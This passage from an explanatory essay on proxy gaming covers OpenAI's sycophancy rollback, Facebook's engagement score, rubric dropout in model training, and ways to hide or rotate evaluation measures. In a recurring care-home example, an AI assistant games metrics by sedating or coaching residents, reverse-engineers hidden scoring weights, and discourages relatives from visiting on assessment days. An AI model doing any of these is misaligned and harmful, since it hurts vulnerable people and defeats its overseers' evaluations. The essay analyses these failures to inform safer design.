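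In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Both accounts are OpenAI's interpretation, and the company did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed only the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The case is therefore good evidence that changes can pass when tested separately and fail when combined, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the main cause.

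### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's news feed is an earlier and closer case, because the company said it was trying to improve well-being. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less in late 2017. That December, Facebook planned a new score for ranking posts, called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). Falling engagement gave the company another reason for the change.

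The score was a weighted sum. Flow's *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the weights from the Journal's report. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on how the people involved knew each other.

A hundred significant comments were therefore worth as much as 3,000 likes before these adjustments, even if the commenters were arguing furiously. BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them critical or from people arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles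 on divisive topics and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

Better weights might have helped, but anger raises comments, reshares and emoji reactions together, so all three measures had the same error. Using the lowest of the three would not have reliably excluded angry arguments either.

The score also let points from some measures compensate for almost any penalty. Facebook reduced the scores of some potentially harmful posts, but *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation of internal documents, describes how points earned elsewhere could offset these reductions. An average post scored a few hundred points, but some could reach a billion, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. After a 90 percent cut, a billion-point post would still have 100 million points.

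According to Canal Meio, a Facebook spokesman replied that the company had tested several versions before launch and kept refining the formula using research and user feedback. The evidence against the score comes mostly from leaked documents and journalists' reports about what spread, and includes no direct measure of users' well-being. It is stronger evidence that the score rewarded angry argument than that it made people's lives worse.

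### Hiding or randomizing the mix

A system that does not know how its designers will combine the measures might be less able to exploit the combination. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this idea for human workers in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). A worker who doesn't know which of two tasks will earn more pay can protect herself by putting effort into both. This gives the employer a better balance of work, although the worker bears more risk.

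The argument depends on the worker's dislike of risk, which an AI that maximizes its expected score does not share. Suppose the care home judges each plan by one of the three measures, chosen at random. A plan's expected score is then the average of its three scores, so the assistant still prefers sedation to ordinary care. The designer could imitate an aversion to risk by giving the scores diminishing returns, but this would work just as well if the assistant knew the formula.

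Randomness can still help while a system is learning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science rubrics, ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step. They show that, before the training method rescales the reward signal, this only adds noise and leaves the signal's expected direction unchanged. The noise is greatest for answers whose reward depends on satisfying a single criterion. They suggest that dropping criteria helps because training reinforces a shortcut less reliably if the criterion it exploits keeps disappearing.

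A stronger AI judge then rated the models' answers to new questions. Late in training, ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for ordinary training. In medicine, ignoring 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than ignoring none, perhaps because the remaining criteria missed something important. Nearly all of these results come from a single training run per setting.

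Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group together, which raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But no way of dropping measures would stop the assistant from choosing Plan D over ordinary care, since D scores 9 on every measure.

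Secrecy may not last long either. Suppose the assistant knows each plan's three scores but not their weights, which add up to 1. If it sees the exact weighted totals for Plans B and C, it can calculate all three weights. If it learns only whether each plan passes a hidden threshold, it can locate the threshold to within 1 percent of its range by testing seven well-chosen plans. Noise slows this down, but the assistant can average it out over repeated trials, with about a hundred times as many trials needed for ten times as much noise.

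A system in training doesn't need to work out the formula, because training strengthens whatever earns reward. Drawing new weights at every step keeps the next draw secret, but the system can still learn which behaviour does well on average. Only measures whose results never influence the system stay hidden for long, and even these may not stay reliable. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming an evaluation to damaging the evaluation itself. For example, a system in a care home might discourage relatives from visiting on the day of an assessment.

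### Adding measures and protecting them

Designers can also add measures as failures appear. For example, after withdrawing its update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly changing the proxy can work under certain conditions. At regular intervals, a person selects the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. If the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step improves the outcome. If the AI also keeps the ignored attributes constant, and the person always pairs the attribute that adds the most with the one that adds the least, the process approaches the best possible state.

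These conditions are hard to meet. Neth points out that the person must measure every attribute when its turn comes and know how much it contributes to true value, and someone who could do this would have little need for a proxy. It also matters whether people notice a failure in time to reverse it. OpenAI restored its earlier model within days, but a resident who spent a year on worthless courses can't get that year back.

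Another option is to use measures that the assistant can raise *only* by making residents better off. A measure that it couldn't influence at all would defeat the purpose, because a measure of welfare should rise when the assistant improves residents' lives. Coached residents will tell a visiting doctor that they are joyful, so the doctor needs other evidence and should choose the questions herself. Similarly, in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, AI judges missed a decline when they used the rubric but detected it when they worked without it.

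Such a measure may lose this property once it becomes a target. Residents' sleep might be a useful check on Plan D, because coaching residents in what to say does little to improve their sleep. But if the designer adds hours of sleep to the objective, the assistant can raise that number by giving residents sedatives.
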